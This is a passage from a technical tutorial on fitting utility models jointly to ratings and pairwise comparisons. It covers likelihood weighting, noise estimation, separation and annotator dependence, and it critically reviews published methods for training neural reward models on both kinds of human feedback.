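$$L(w) = -\sum_{\text{ratings}} \frac{(r_n - z_n\cdot w)^2}{2\tau^2} + \sum_{\text{votes}} \big[y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big] - \tfrac12\, w^\top P w$$

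The first sum is the logarithm of the normal curve, without its constants. In the second, $p_n = \sigma(z_n \cdot w)$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and $y_n$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The last term comes from a normal prior centred on zero with precision matrix $P$, which makes large weights less probable.

To find the peak we need the slope. The derivative of $\log\sigma(\eta)$ is $1-\sigma(\eta)$, and the derivative of $\log(1-\sigma(\eta))$ is $-\sigma(\eta)$. Each vote therefore adds its row multiplied by the actual answer minus the expected one. Each rating adds the same thing divided by $\tau^2$:

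$$g(w) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_{\text{ratings}} (r_n - z_n\cdot w)\,z_n + \sum_{\text{votes}} (y_n - p_n)\,z_n - Pw$$

Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the information matrix:

$$H(w) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_{\text{ratings}} z_n z_n^\top + \sum_{\text{votes}} p_n(1-p_n)\, z_n z_n^\top + P$$

So a rating has a Fisher information of $1/\tau^2$ and a vote has $p_n(1-p_n)$, which is never more than a quarter.

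### A against B

Suppose responses A and B each have eight independent ratings with an error standard deviation of 1, and A's average is 0.40 higher. A also wins 14 of 20 comparisons with B. The neutral level affects both responses' ratings equally, so we only need to estimate the gap $d = u_A - u_B$. We leave out the prior.

The ratings alone give a gap of 0.40. The difference between the two averages has a variance of $1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25$, so the gap has a precision of 4 and a standard error of 0.50. The votes alone give $d = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Their information is $20 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 4.2$, so the standard error is 0.49.

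For both together, the slope is zero when

$$4\,(0.40 - d) + 14 - 20\,\sigma(d) = 0$$

Newton's method solves this by repeatedly moving $d$ by the slope divided by the information. At $d = 0$ the slope is $1.6 + 14 - 10 = 5.6$ and the information is $4 + 5 = 9$, so the first step moves $d$ to 0.62. At 0.62 the slope is about 0.10 and the information is 8.5, so the second step adds 0.01. The estimate is 0.63, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{8.5} = 0.34$.

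If the analyst wrongly sets the rating error to 0.5, the 4 in the equation becomes 16, and the estimate falls to 0.50 with a stated standard error of 0.22.

| Data | Estimated gap | Stated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Comparisons | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Both, rating error taken as 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The estimate in the last row is less accurate than the correct fit, even though its reported standard error is smaller. When the true rating error is 1, weighting the data this way gives an actual standard error of about 0.40. The correct 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 1.30 and leaves open which response is better, but the wrong one runs from 0.07 to 0.93, so the analyst would conclude that A is better.

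### The noise levels set the weights

Halving the assumed rating error had the same effect on the estimate as entering every rating four times. Similarly, if an analyst multiplies the rating term by 2 because ratings "matter more", the result is the same as assuming that the rating variance is half its actual value. The relative weight of the two formats is therefore an assumption about their noise, which can be checked against the data.

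Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) do set a weight by hand in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They combine scores and comparisons from language-model judges, raising the comparison likelihood to the power $\omega$ and the score likelihood to the power $1-\omega$. Their choice of $\omega = 0.5$ halves both log-likelihoods, which leaves the peak of the combined likelihood where it was but doubles the weight of any prior relative to the data. With $\omega = 0.8$, the A and B example would give a gap of 0.76, the same as if the rating error were 2.

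Tuning $\omega$ cannot reconcile the two scales, although Katoch and colleagues warn that $\omega$ needs careful selection when the scales are combined. In their formulas, scores and comparisons respond equally steeply to utility. If scores actually respond half as steeply, the two formats imply different utility gaps, and changing $\omega$ only moves the estimate from one gap towards the other. A separate gain for the scores would reconcile the two gaps.

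With noise-based weights, a small or noisy set of ratings automatically has little influence. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues added ratings to their comparisons of distorted photographs, the new scale had a correlation of 0.999 with the old one. They suggest this is because there were far fewer ratings than comparisons.

### When there is only one peak

With the noise levels and gain fixed, $L$ is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards in any direction, because each term is a concave function of a linear predictor and a sum of concave functions is concave. This holds for normal ratings, logistic and probit answers, and ordered categories with fixed cut-points. People call the problem convex because optimisers usually minimise $-L$. Any local maximum of $L$ is also a global maximum. However, $L$ can have many maximisers if the data don't fully identify $w$, or it can keep rising without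 reaching a maximum. A normal prior on every entry of $w$ prevents both.

The guarantee no longer holds when the analyst also estimates the rating noise, because the squared errors are then divided by an unknown and the function is no longer concave. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say they include a normal prior on the utilities to enforce convexity. The prior removes the flat directions among the utilities, but it can't make the whole problem convex when the noise ratio is also unknown.

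The global maximum of the likelihood can also give the wrong answer. If each response has its own utility and a single rating, setting every utility equal to its rating leaves no errors, and the likelihood grows without limit as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. With two ratings per response and no other data, maximum likelihood estimates the noise variance at half its true value on average, however many responses there are, because each estimated utility is the midpoint of its two ratings.

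The cure is to allow for the uncertainty in the utilities when estimating the noise. If the scores are already in units of utility, the update is

$$\tau^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{ratings}}\Big[(r_n - z_n\cdot\hat w)^2 + z_n^\top H^{-1} z_n\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings and $\hat w$ is the current fit. The second term is the variance of the predicted rating. In the case of two ratings per response, it restores the missing half.

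### The algorithm

1. **Prepare the rows.** Write one row per judgement, fix the unit by giving the votes a logistic scale of 1, and choose a prior. A project that merges several datasets needs a separate gain, offset and noise level for each, as in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*. That work also found that a prior made the estimates more precise when each pair had few comparisons.
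2. **Choose starting values.** Zero is good enough for $w$, because with fixed noise every start leads to the same peak. Take the gain and the noise level from the pilot study.
3. **Fit $w$ with the noise fixed.** Newton's method replaces $w$ by $w + H^{-1}g$ until the slope is practically zero. If a step lowers $L$, halve it. With tens of thousands of weights, $H$ may be too large to store, and L-BFGS is the usual alternative. It estimates the curvature from the last few gradients without building $H$. Both Fageot and colleagues and Katoch and colleagues use a version of it.
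4. **Update the noise,** then return to step 3 and repeat until neither changes. If the gain is also unknown, try a range of values for the gain, offset and noise level. Fit $w$ for each combination and keep the one with the highest value of $L(\hat w) - \tfrac12\log\det H$. Here $L$ has to include the normal curve's constants and the factor for the gain, since they now vary. The second term corrects for the width of the peak and prevents the collapse to zero noise.
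5. **Repeat from other starting values** for the noise and gain. If two good fits imply different utility gaps, the design needs more responses with both kinds of judgement.
6. **Calculate standard errors** by one of the methods below.

The quickest method is the Laplace approximation, which approximates the distribution of $w$ as normal with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The variance of a gap with row $z$ is then $z^\top H^{-1}z$. *Hybrid-MST* (2018), a method for choosing which pairs to compare, uses the same approximation for Bradley–Terry scores. Goldberger and Rudi also approximate the distribution of the utilities as normal, and list Laplace as one of three ways to do so. They could have sampled from the exact distribution instead, but their method for choosing the next judgement needs a formula.

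Analysts should report standard errors for the differences between items' utilities rather than for individual utilities. Goldberger and Rudi point out that ratings provide information about the average utility of all the items, which makes each utility more certain but doesn't help rank the items.

The Laplace approximation leaves out uncertainty about the noise level, and it works poorly when the peak is lopsided. A bootstrap avoids both problems but requires refitting the model hundreds of times. The version that resamples annotators, described for the pilot study, also allows for dependence between one person's answers. A parametric bootstrap simulates new answers from the fitted model and refits the model to each simulated dataset. Katoch and colleagues prefer it when earlier results determine which pairs to compare next, because the simulation can also repeat how those pairs are chosen.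 But it assumes that the model is right, so it can't reveal that answers are more scattered or more alike than the model allows.

### What SCoRa guarantees

Fageot and colleagues prove three properties of the estimates from SCoRa, their root-law model. In the proofs, they treat each rating as a comparison with a fictitious item at the neutral level. To include this item, they add an entry to every feature vector. The entry is 0 for real items and 1 for the fictitious item, whose other features are all 0. Any result they prove for comparisons with mixed root laws then also holds for ratings.

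In this family, each answer contributes $r\eta - K(\eta)$ to the log-likelihood. The second derivative of $K$ is a variance, so it can't be negative, and each contribution is concave. The normal priors on $w$ and the neutral level make the log-posterior strongly concave, so it has exactly one maximum. The proof needs these priors and requires the root laws to be fixed in advance. When every item has its own utility and no other features, adding the same constant to all utilities and the neutral level doesn't change the likelihood. Only the priors then determine where zero lies, so the estimated neutral level is meaningful only relative to the utilities.

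**Monotonicity.** If someone changes an answer in favour of A over B, the estimated gap between A and B can't fall. Raising the answer by a small amount $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon z_n$ to the slope, which moves the peak by $\epsilon H^{-1}z_n$ and the gap by

$$\epsilon\, z_n^\top H^{-1} z_n \ge 0$$

This is $\epsilon$ times the Laplace variance of the gap, so one answer changes a poorly known gap more than a well-known one.

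The guarantee covers only the pair that the person judged. Suppose length is the only feature, and a third response, C, is longer than A, which is longer than B. A stronger vote for A over B raises the weight on length, which raises C's score more than A's, so A falls further behind C. Goldberger and Rudi note that a rating of one item can even reverse the estimated order of two others.

Monotonicity also requires fixed noise levels. If the analyst re-estimates them after each change, one extremely high rating for A can raise the estimated rating noise so much that all the ratings lose their weight. The gap then moves towards B if the comparisons favour B.

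Adding a judgement widens the gap if the answer is higher than the model predicted and narrows it if the answer is lower. An annotator who calls a strong favourite "slightly better" can therefore reduce its lead. A plain win-or-lose vote for the favourite can't do this, because the model never predicts a win with complete certainty, so the vote is always higher than the prediction.

**Bounded influence.** Adding, removing or changing one answer can move the estimated utilities only by a limited amount, and $k$ such edits can move them at most $k$ times as far. This is because a bounded answer can change the slope only by a limited amount, and the prior's curvature limits how far the peak moves in response. If each item has its own utility, all prior variances are 1 and all answers lie between −1 and 1, one edit can move the whole utility vector a distance of at most 4. This is four times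 the prior standard deviation of a single utility, so the bound rules out only extreme damage.

In practice the effect is much smaller. In the A and B example, which has no prior, one more vote for A would raise the gap by about 0.04, and one more vote for B would lower it by about 0.07.

This last guarantee needs bounded answers and a finite prior variance, and it gets weaker as the prior gets wider. With normally distributed rating errors, the formula gives an infinite bound. A mistyped rating of A that is 10 units too high would raise the gap between A and B by about 0.6. One that is 100 units too high would raise it by about 11, because the votes do little to limit the gap once it is large. None of the three properties shows that the estimates are accurate. Fageot and colleagues tested the estimator only on simulated answers. With 100 items and judgements that took equal effort, the estimated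 utilities approached the true ones as the data grew, whether the data were ratings, comparisons or half of each.

### When one side always wins

Suppose A wins all 20 comparisons. With comparisons alone, the likelihood keeps rising as $d$ grows, so $d$ has no finite estimate. Statisticians call this separation. With features, it happens whenever some change to $w$ moves at least one vote's predictor towards the observed winner and none away from it. For example, if the longer response wins every time, the weight on length has no finite estimate.

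Separation is normal when each response has its own utility and annotators see each pair once, because one response in every pair has then won all of its comparisons with the other. The size of the estimated gap between them depends entirely on the prior. If the utilities have independent priors with variance 1, each winner's estimated utility is 0.67 higher than the loser's, and with variance 10 it is 2.1 higher. Reward models avoid this only because the responses they score share features.

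Adding the eight ratings each of A and B to the 20 straight wins solves the problem, giving a finite gap of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.37. The two formats imply considerably different gaps, so an analyst should check whether they measure the same thing before relying on the result.

Firth's penalty is a common remedy when there are no ratings. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. For a single pair, this is the same as adding half a win to each side, so 20 wins out of 20 give a gap of $\log(20.5/0.5) = 3.7$. Katoch and colleagues advise against using the penalty with adaptive designs because they say it introduces bias there.

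Comparisons also have no unique solution when their graph is disconnected, and ratings help there too. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues could not scale the Mechanical Turk age comparisons without the ratings for this reason, but could fit the two jointly. They also simulated 30 observers who left out a fifth of the ratings and whose comparisons formed two unconnected groups. The joint fit had an error of 0.126, almost as low as the 0.116 from fully connected comparisons that took about the same time. Ratings alone took half as long but had an error of 0.220.

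### Shortcut one: turning ratings into pairs

Many developers avoid a joint likelihood by converting one format into the other. More often, they convert ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, which lets them fit all the data with ordinary Bradley–Terry software.

In the A and B example, eight ratings of each response make 64 pairs, and with a true gap of 0.40 we expect A to have the higher score in about 39 of them. A Bradley–Terry fit that treats these pairs as independent votes gives a gap of 0.45 with a stated standard error of 0.26. The real standard error is about 0.6, because the 64 pairs contain only 16 independent ratings. Adding the 20 real votes gives a gap of 0.54 with a stated standard error of 0.23, compared with 0.63 and 0.34 from the joint likelihood. Treating the pairs as independent has almost the same effect as assuming the rating error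 is half its true size. Using each rating in only one pair avoids the double counting but discards nearly 40% of the information in the ratings, because a win by 3 points counts the same as a win by 0.1.

Converted pairs also measure the gap in the wrong unit. If the rating noise were 2, the same gap of 0.40 would be estimated as about 0.23, because the higher-rated response would be the better one less often. The conversion also discards the neutral level, which only the ratings provided.

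*Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), a study of sensations that focused ultrasound produces on the skin, used this shortcut to save effort. Participants rated the stimuli on a seven-point scale, then compared only those with similar ratings. The researchers used the ratings to fill in results for the skipped pairs, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the actual and filled-in comparisons together. Choosing pairs this way is sensible, but the model treats the filled-in results as comparisons someone made and counts the same ratings many times.

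A better reason for taking differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt is that this cancels anything that depends only on the prompt, while preserving how much higher one answer was rated than another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting these differences with fitting the ratings directly. If ratings contain an arbitrary shift for each prompt, a direct fit can wrongly attribute part of that shift to the features. When the reward function is one of a finite list, only the direct fit's error bound includes a term for this mistake. The paper also gives an example where the direct fit fails and the fit to differences succeeds.

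For rewards that are linear in the features, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better, because taking differences can raise the variance of the estimate. Suppose each prompt has two answers, and length has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts but 0.5 among answers to the same prompt. Differences then keep only a tenth of the information about the weight on length. If prompts do not shift the ratings, losing the other nine-tenths brings no benefit.

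A compromise between taking differences and fitting the ratings directly is to give each prompt its own offset in the joint likelihood, with a normal prior on the offsets. A very wide prior has the same effect as taking differences, and a very narrow one has the same effect as a direct fit. The width can be estimated from the data. The offsets add columns to the design matrix, but the problem remains concave for any fixed width.

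### Shortcut two: turning win rates into scores

The opposite conversion scores each response by its share of wins and averages that score with the ratings. This can misrank responses because a win rate depends on the opponents. A response with a utility of 2 wins half the time against its equals, while a response with a utility of 0 wins 88% of the time against opponents at −2, so the worse response gets the higher win rate.

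The image scores in TID2013, a collection of distorted photographs, are vote counts from a Swiss tournament, which pairs images with similar records, so strong images faced strong opponents. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues rescaled the data with Thurstone's model and 15,000 extra comparisons that linked different photographs to one another and to the originals. The new scores correlated at 0.94 with the vote counts, but some images moved substantially.

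Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 language models in six tournament designs. In the unbalanced designs, including the Swiss one, the accuracy of rankings by win rate or average score leveled off well below that of their joint model, even with the largest samples. They did not include an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in that test, so the results show the weakness of raw averages more than the benefit of combining formats.

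A more careful conversion passes the win rate through the link function first. A's 14 wins out of 20 become a gap of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.49, and the precision-weighted average of this gap and the one from the ratings is 0.63, the same as the joint fit. This shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the joint fit when a pair has many votes and neither side wins nearly all of them. With one vote per pair it fails, because the link function turns one win and no losses into an infinite gap. Adding half a win to each side keeps the gap finite, but each vote then becomes a gap of 1.1 in favour of the winner. On average, a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.5 and a true gap of 3 as 1.0, so large gaps shrink the most.

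### Several answers from one annotator

The assumption of independent errors often fails because most annotators give many answers and have their own habits. Goldberger and Rudi treat differences between annotators as part of the noise, which keeps the model simple but can give the wrong weights.

A model that ignores annotator offsets can also give the ratings too little weight. Suppose the same eight people rated both A and B, and the rating variance of 1 consists of 0.36 from annotator offsets and 0.64 from other errors, as in the earlier example. The offsets cancel in the difference, so its standard error from the ratings is 0.40, not the 0.50 calculated when offsets are ignored. Including an offset for each annotator in the model gives a joint estimate of 0.58 with a standard error of 0.30.

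Ignoring dependence among comparisons usually makes the results look too certain. Suppose 50 annotators cast 100 votes each, and some of them like long answers more than others do. If that gives two votes by the same person a correlation of only 0.05 in what they imply about length, the variance of the estimated weight on length is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 \approx 6$ times what it would be if the votes were independent. The 5,000 votes then give about as much information about the average taste in length as 840 independent ones, and more votes from the same 50 people would add little.

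Some of the judges' habits can be added to the model as extra columns, and the problem stays concave. Besides each judge's strictness, Katoch and colleagues include terms for an answer's position, its length and whether the judge comes from the same company as the model it is judging. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations judged by GPT-4, they estimate the same-company effect at 0.41 on the logistic scale but give no interval. The corrected model reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model.

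For any dependence that remains, the analyst can correct the standard errors without changing the estimate. Let $g_k$ be the total that annotator $k$'s answers contribute to the slope at $\hat w$. With many annotators and a weak prior, the covariance of $\hat w$ is approximately

$$H^{-1}\Big(\sum_k g_k g_k^\top\Big)H^{-1}$$

If the answers are independent and the noise levels are right, the middle matrix is close to $H$ and the formula reduces to the Laplace covariance. If an annotator's answers err in the same direction, $g_k$ is large and the standard errors grow. The formula is reliable only with at least several dozen annotators, and it doesn't correct the relative weights of the two formats.

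Repeated prompts create the same problem as repeated annotators. Lee and colleagues analyse data with several answers to each prompt and find that part of their error bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Ten ratings for each of 1,000 prompts may therefore reveal less about new prompts than one rating for each of 10,000. When both annotators and prompts repeat, the analyst should resample both in the bootstrap.

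## Training a neural reward model on both kinds of data

The models so far computed utility as $x_i \cdot w$, with fixed features $x_i$ and fitted weights $w$. A neural reward model also learns the features. Its score $s_i$ for response $i$ replaces $x_i \cdot w$ and depends on all the network's parameters $\theta$, often several billion. A rating then depends on $s_i$ plus an offset, and a comparison depends on $s_i - s_j$.

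### What carries over from the linear model

The likelihoods carry over unchanged to a neural reward model, and so do the limits on what the data can identify. Comparisons within a prompt still can't determine the prompt's level, and a rating scale with an unknown gain still needs an overlap set. The gradient of the log-likelihood also keeps its form, with each vote adding the actual answer minus the expected one, multiplied by a row. The row is now $\nabla_\theta s_i - \nabla_\theta s_j$, the difference between the scores' gradients, and it changes during training.

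With a neural reward model, the loss is still a convex function of the scores, but no longer of the parameters. A tiny network that multiplies a feature $x$ by two weights to give the score $abx$ shows why. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ give identical scores and so identical losses. Halfway between them, at $a = b = 0$, every score is zero. If the scores at the first two settings predict people's answers better than all-zero scores do, the loss is higher at the midpoint, which can't happen with a convex function. Two training runs with different random starting values can therefore end with different scores, even on the same data.

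Using a neural network also rules out simple standard errors. With 7 billion parameters, the information matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, and it would have no inverse if some parameter changes left every score the same. One alternative is to treat the trained network's features as fixed and apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer, which for LLaMA 7B needs only a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The resulting standard errors are usually too small because they leave out uncertainty about the features. Training several networks on resampled annotators and measuring how much their scores differ reflects the uncertainty better but takes much more compute.

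The scale of the scores also needs more care. A large network can order nearly every training pair correctly and then keep lowering the comparison loss by widening all the gaps between scores. The size of the gaps then depends partly on when the developer stops training. Ratings with a known gain limit this widening, because gaps that are too wide raise the rating error.

### Where λ comes from

Developers who train one score on both kinds of data usually add a comparison loss to a weighted squared error:

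$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})}\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{ratings}} (r_i - s_i)^2$$

The first sum is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probabilities. For the second, suppose the ratings are in units of utility, with the offset removed, and have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative logarithm of the normal curve is

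$$\frac{(r_i - s_i)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms don't depend on the network, so minimising $\mathcal{L}$ is maximum likelihood exactly when

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

For a rating noise of 0.8, $\lambda$ is $1/1.28$, or about 0.78. For a noise of 1.6, it is about 0.20. As in the linear model, choosing this weight means assuming a noise level.

The weight on the squared error depends on the units. In the earlier slider example, one unit of utility corresponded to 15 points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. The squared error in slider points is $(r_i - 15s_i - b)^2$, and its correct weight is $1/(2\times12^2)$, or about 0.0035. Using 0.78 here would give the ratings 225 times too much weight.

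The weight on the rating loss also depends on whether the code sums or averages the losses. Many training programs average each loss over its own batch. The weight on the averaged rating loss should then be $\lambda$ times the number of ratings divided by the number of comparisons. With 20,000 ratings, 40,000 comparisons and $\sigma = 0.8$, the weight is 0.39.

Letting the network learn $\lambda$ is risky. Without the $\log\sigma$ term, the loss is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the ratings. Even if the term is included, the estimated noise can fall to zero, as in the linear fit, if the network memorises its training ratings. It is safer to estimate the noise from errors on held-out ratings, although this gives too high an estimate because those errors include the network's own mistakes.

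Squared error also lets a single rating have a large effect on training. The derivative of the comparison loss with respect to a score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however surprising the vote. For a rating, the magnitude is $|r_i - s_i|/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.8$, this reaches 1 when the rating is 0.64 units from the score and 7.8 when it is 5 units away. An ordered logit for ratings with unit noise avoids this because its derivative also stays between −1 and 1, so one mistyped rating can't outweigh a whole batch of votes.

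The rating term can also use differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt, as in the linear case. Lee and colleagues tested this by fitting linear scores to the frozen internal features of a small Llama model. They used 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored by three published reward models rather than by people. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, using differences led to better choices of response for all three reward models. With 512 per prompt, the shortfall from the best available response was 10% to 24% smaller. Human datasets usually have only two to four responses per prompt, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer differences for them.

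### Three ways to connect the data

A developer can join the two kinds of data at different points in the network:

- One score: response → network → utility → a rating likelihood and a comparison likelihood.
- Shared features: response → network → features → a rating output with its own loss, and a comparison output with its own loss.
- Separate models: response → rating network → first score; response → comparison network → second score; then the average of the two.

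Only the first design estimates a single utility. The design with shared features has two preference vectors, which can rank responses differently. Constraining its rating output to be a positive multiple of its comparison output, plus an offset, would turn it into the first design. Separate models have different features as well as different preference vectors.

The names of these methods can be misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a "pointwise" and a "pairwise" reward model, but both learn from comparisons. The pointwise model scores each response separately, while the pairwise model reads both responses together and picks the better one. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trains two outputs on shared features, but the second learns to write critiques, using examples from GPT-5, and doesn't predict ratings.

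### One score, several likelihoods

The most direct test of the first design comes from robotics-style control problems. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one hidden reward from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations (examples of good behaviour) and stops (moments when a supervisor halts the agent). People would judge a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), and the trajectory's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards.

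For every state and action, the network gives a mean reward and a variance. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a reward for each state and action from the network's current distribution.
2. Add the rewards along each trajectory.
3. Compute the likelihood of every answer, using Bradley–Terry for comparisons and ordered logit for ratings. Demonstrations and stops have likelihoods of their own, which need a second network to estimate how well the agent could still do.
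4. Adjust the parameters to raise the total log-likelihood, minus a penalty for moving far from a standard normal prior.

This is variational inference, which approximates the distribution of plausible rewards by a simpler one whose parameters the network can learn.

Baur and colleagues present it as a main advantage that their method needs no hand-set weights between feedback types. Their formula contains no such weights, but its noise parameters also determine how much each type counts. Their comparison model has a precision $\beta$, while their rating model has a fixed unit noise. Setting $\beta = 1$ therefore assumes that a rating and a comparison are equally noisy. They note that one could infer such parameters from the data.

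All the feedback was simulated. The researchers trained agents on the inferred rewards and scored them on the true ones, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an agent trained on the true reward:

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | All four, one reward | All four, separate rewards averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 80.4 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
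| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 46.5 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 74.4 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 97.9 | not reported |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 | not reported |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 56.6 | 115.7 | 93.5 | 59.9 |

The last two columns are the most useful because they compare the first design with the third. One shared reward was better in all four tasks that have both figures, and by a wide margin in three of them. The comparison with single types is less fair, since the combined model had more data. On the grids it had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, a demonstration and 256 stops, while the comparison model had only the 64 comparisons. With the total number of answers held fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative type was often better.

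They also tested what happens when people give noisier feedback than the model assumes. On the sparse grid, the score of a model trained only on comparisons fell from 80 to 20, while the combined model's fell only from 100 to 90. Noisier ratings did not lower the combined model's score, but noisier demonstrations halved it, so its performance probably depended heavily on the demonstrations. Each figure averages only ten runs, and the results are little evidence of how ratings and comparisons would balance each other without demonstrations.

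### Shared features with separate outputs

The main language-model study, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), uses the second design. It puts two linear outputs on one language model. The first gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The second learns to predict several ratings, such as the five from HelpSteer2, by minimizing squared error.

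Their formula adds the average comparison loss and the average rating loss with equal weight. If taken literally, with 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated responses, the formula corresponds to $\lambda = 2$ in the summed loss, or a rating noise of 0.5 points on the five-point scale. A wrong $\lambda$ matters less here than in the first design because the outputs have separate weights. It changes how strongly each kind of data shapes the shared features, but doesn't force the two scales to match.

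#### The claimed link between the losses

To connect the two losses, Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that the logistic curve's slope is never more than 1/4. An error in the utility gap therefore causes an error in the preference probability at most a quarter as large. They conclude that the average probability error is at most

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores.

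The constant in the bound is slightly too small. Suppose A and B have equal utility, but the model scores A 0.3 too high and B 0.3 too low. The MSE is 0.09, so the bound is 0.106. But the predicted gap is 0.6, which gives A a 64.6% chance of winning instead of 50%, an error of 0.146. The bound holds if the errors in the two scores aren't negatively correlated. Otherwise the bound should be $\tfrac12\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, which is 0.15 here.

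A bigger limitation is that accurate scores on the right scale give accurate preferences, but accurate preferences don't guarantee accurate scores. Adding 3 to every exact score, for example, leaves the preferences perfect but raises the MSE to 9. The bound also applies only when both errors are measured on the same score. In the two-output model, the squared error is measured on the rating output, and a small error there doesn't guarantee that the comparison output is accurate. The argument therefore justifies training on both losses better for the first design than for the one they built.

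They also argue that joint training lowers the error of both outputs, because the second kind of data adds Fisher information about the shared features. This standard argument assumes that one set of features can fit both kinds of answer without bias, and that there is enough data for large-sample theory to apply. If the two kinds need different features, joint training can make either output worse.

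#### Results and the 7B model

The experiments look better than the theory. On RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better response higher, both outputs improved when the researchers trained them together on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings:

| Base model | Comparison output, trained alone | Trained jointly | Rating output, trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
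| Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The strongest competing method scored 69.5 and 76.4, so the lead over it is much smaller than the lead over plain Bradley–Terry. To get one number from the rating output, the researchers averaged all the ratings, which treats more verbose answers as better. That partly explains why this output did badly on its own.

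The HelpSteer2 ratings came from people. In a larger version of the experiment, with 400,000 comparisons, GPT models supplied the ratings. The researchers also used the joint model to train language models and to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The joint model's choices kept improving as the number of answers grew, while the plain model's choices eventually got worse in several tests. However, the quality scores came from another reward model.

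A 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 88.8, which is practically a tie, though the headline claim is that the smaller model won. Both learned from 20,000 rated responses, but the smaller model also had 40,000 comparisons. It also needed an extra network, trained on the comparisons, that sets the weight of each rating dimension for a given prompt. The same base model, trained on the same data, scored 79.9 with a plain average of the ratings. A 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0. The result shows that comparisons can make up for a lack of ratings, but not that joint training is as good as a tenfold increase in size.

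In a smaller experiment, the researchers turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both the ratings and the comparisons. Adding the comparisons raised the score of the model's rating output from 51.3 to 56.8, where guessing gives 50. The comparisons contained no new human judgements, so the gain must come from how the extra loss affects training. Some of the gain in the main experiments may have the same cause.

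### Separate models, averaged afterwards

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons. They used squared error for ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons. They then combined the models by averaging their outputs, or by giving more weight to models that were more certain.

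The study covers ten simulated control tasks, with 10,000 pieces of each of six kinds of feedback. Again, no people took part. Software calculated every answer from the true reward and left out pairs of trajectories that were nearly equal. The combined reward did as well as the best single kind of feedback when training a cheetah to run. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, a few well-chosen kinds seemed to work better than all six. Metz and colleagues fairly call the method a proof of concept.

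Averaging the scores of separate comparison and slider models easily fails because the models may use different units. Suppose the comparison model puts A 2 units above B, and the slider model puts B 10 points above A. The plain average puts B ahead by 4. If 15 slider points equal one unit of utility, the slider gap is only 0.67 units, and the average puts A ahead by 0.67. The comparison model's scores for each prompt are also only defined up to an added constant, so averaged scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts.

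Zhang and colleagues also tried this design with language models, averaging the scores of a rating model and a comparison model they had trained separately. The average worked well as a reward for reinforcement learning, but it was worse than the comparison model alone at picking the best of many answers, because the rating model was weaker. Averaging is still useful when developers can't retrain the models, as long as they first convert both scores to a common unit.

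### Training on one kind of data and then the other

HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al., 2024) describes the best-known reward model trained on both human ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model first to predict the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons, rather than adding the two losses. The model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains comparisons without separate ratings, so developers who use only that dataset can't train a model this way.

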